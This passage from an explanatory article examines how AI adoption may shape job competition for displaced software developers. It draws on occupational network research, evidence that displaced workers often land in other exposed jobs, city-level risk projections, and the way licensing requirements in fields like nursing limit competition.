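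The model also supports the optimists on one point, because cognitive skills transferred between occupations more easily than manual ones. But its estimates of how readily people move are based on how they responded to industrial robots and older software, and office workers may respond differently to AI.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues drew a network in which occupations are linked if they share work activities. The most exposed groups (management, office support, and business and finance) were in the middle of the network. People in these jobs have many possible moves, but the jobs are also stepping stones for workers in other occupations. If employers cut them, a developer could lose both a possible next job and a route to a better one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers displaced by AI often find their next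 job in another exposed occupation, and that those aged 35 and over have been hit hardest.

Competition will probably be worst where technology workers already live. Gupta and Kumar project that 78% to 92% of administrative and financial occupations in the leading technology cities will pass their threshold for moderate risk by 2027, but that none will in the next group of cities. If their assumptions about adoption are roughly right, a developer in San Francisco who wants to work in finance might do better in a smaller city, where she would have more time to learn the field before AI changed it.

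Entry requirements affect competition too. Anyone can apply for an unlicensed office job, so an influx of displaced workers could quickly push down its pay. Nursing schools have a limited number of places, and each student needs supervised time with patients. A developer may have to wait for a place if thousands of others apply, but once she qualifies, she will face less competition than she would for an office job.
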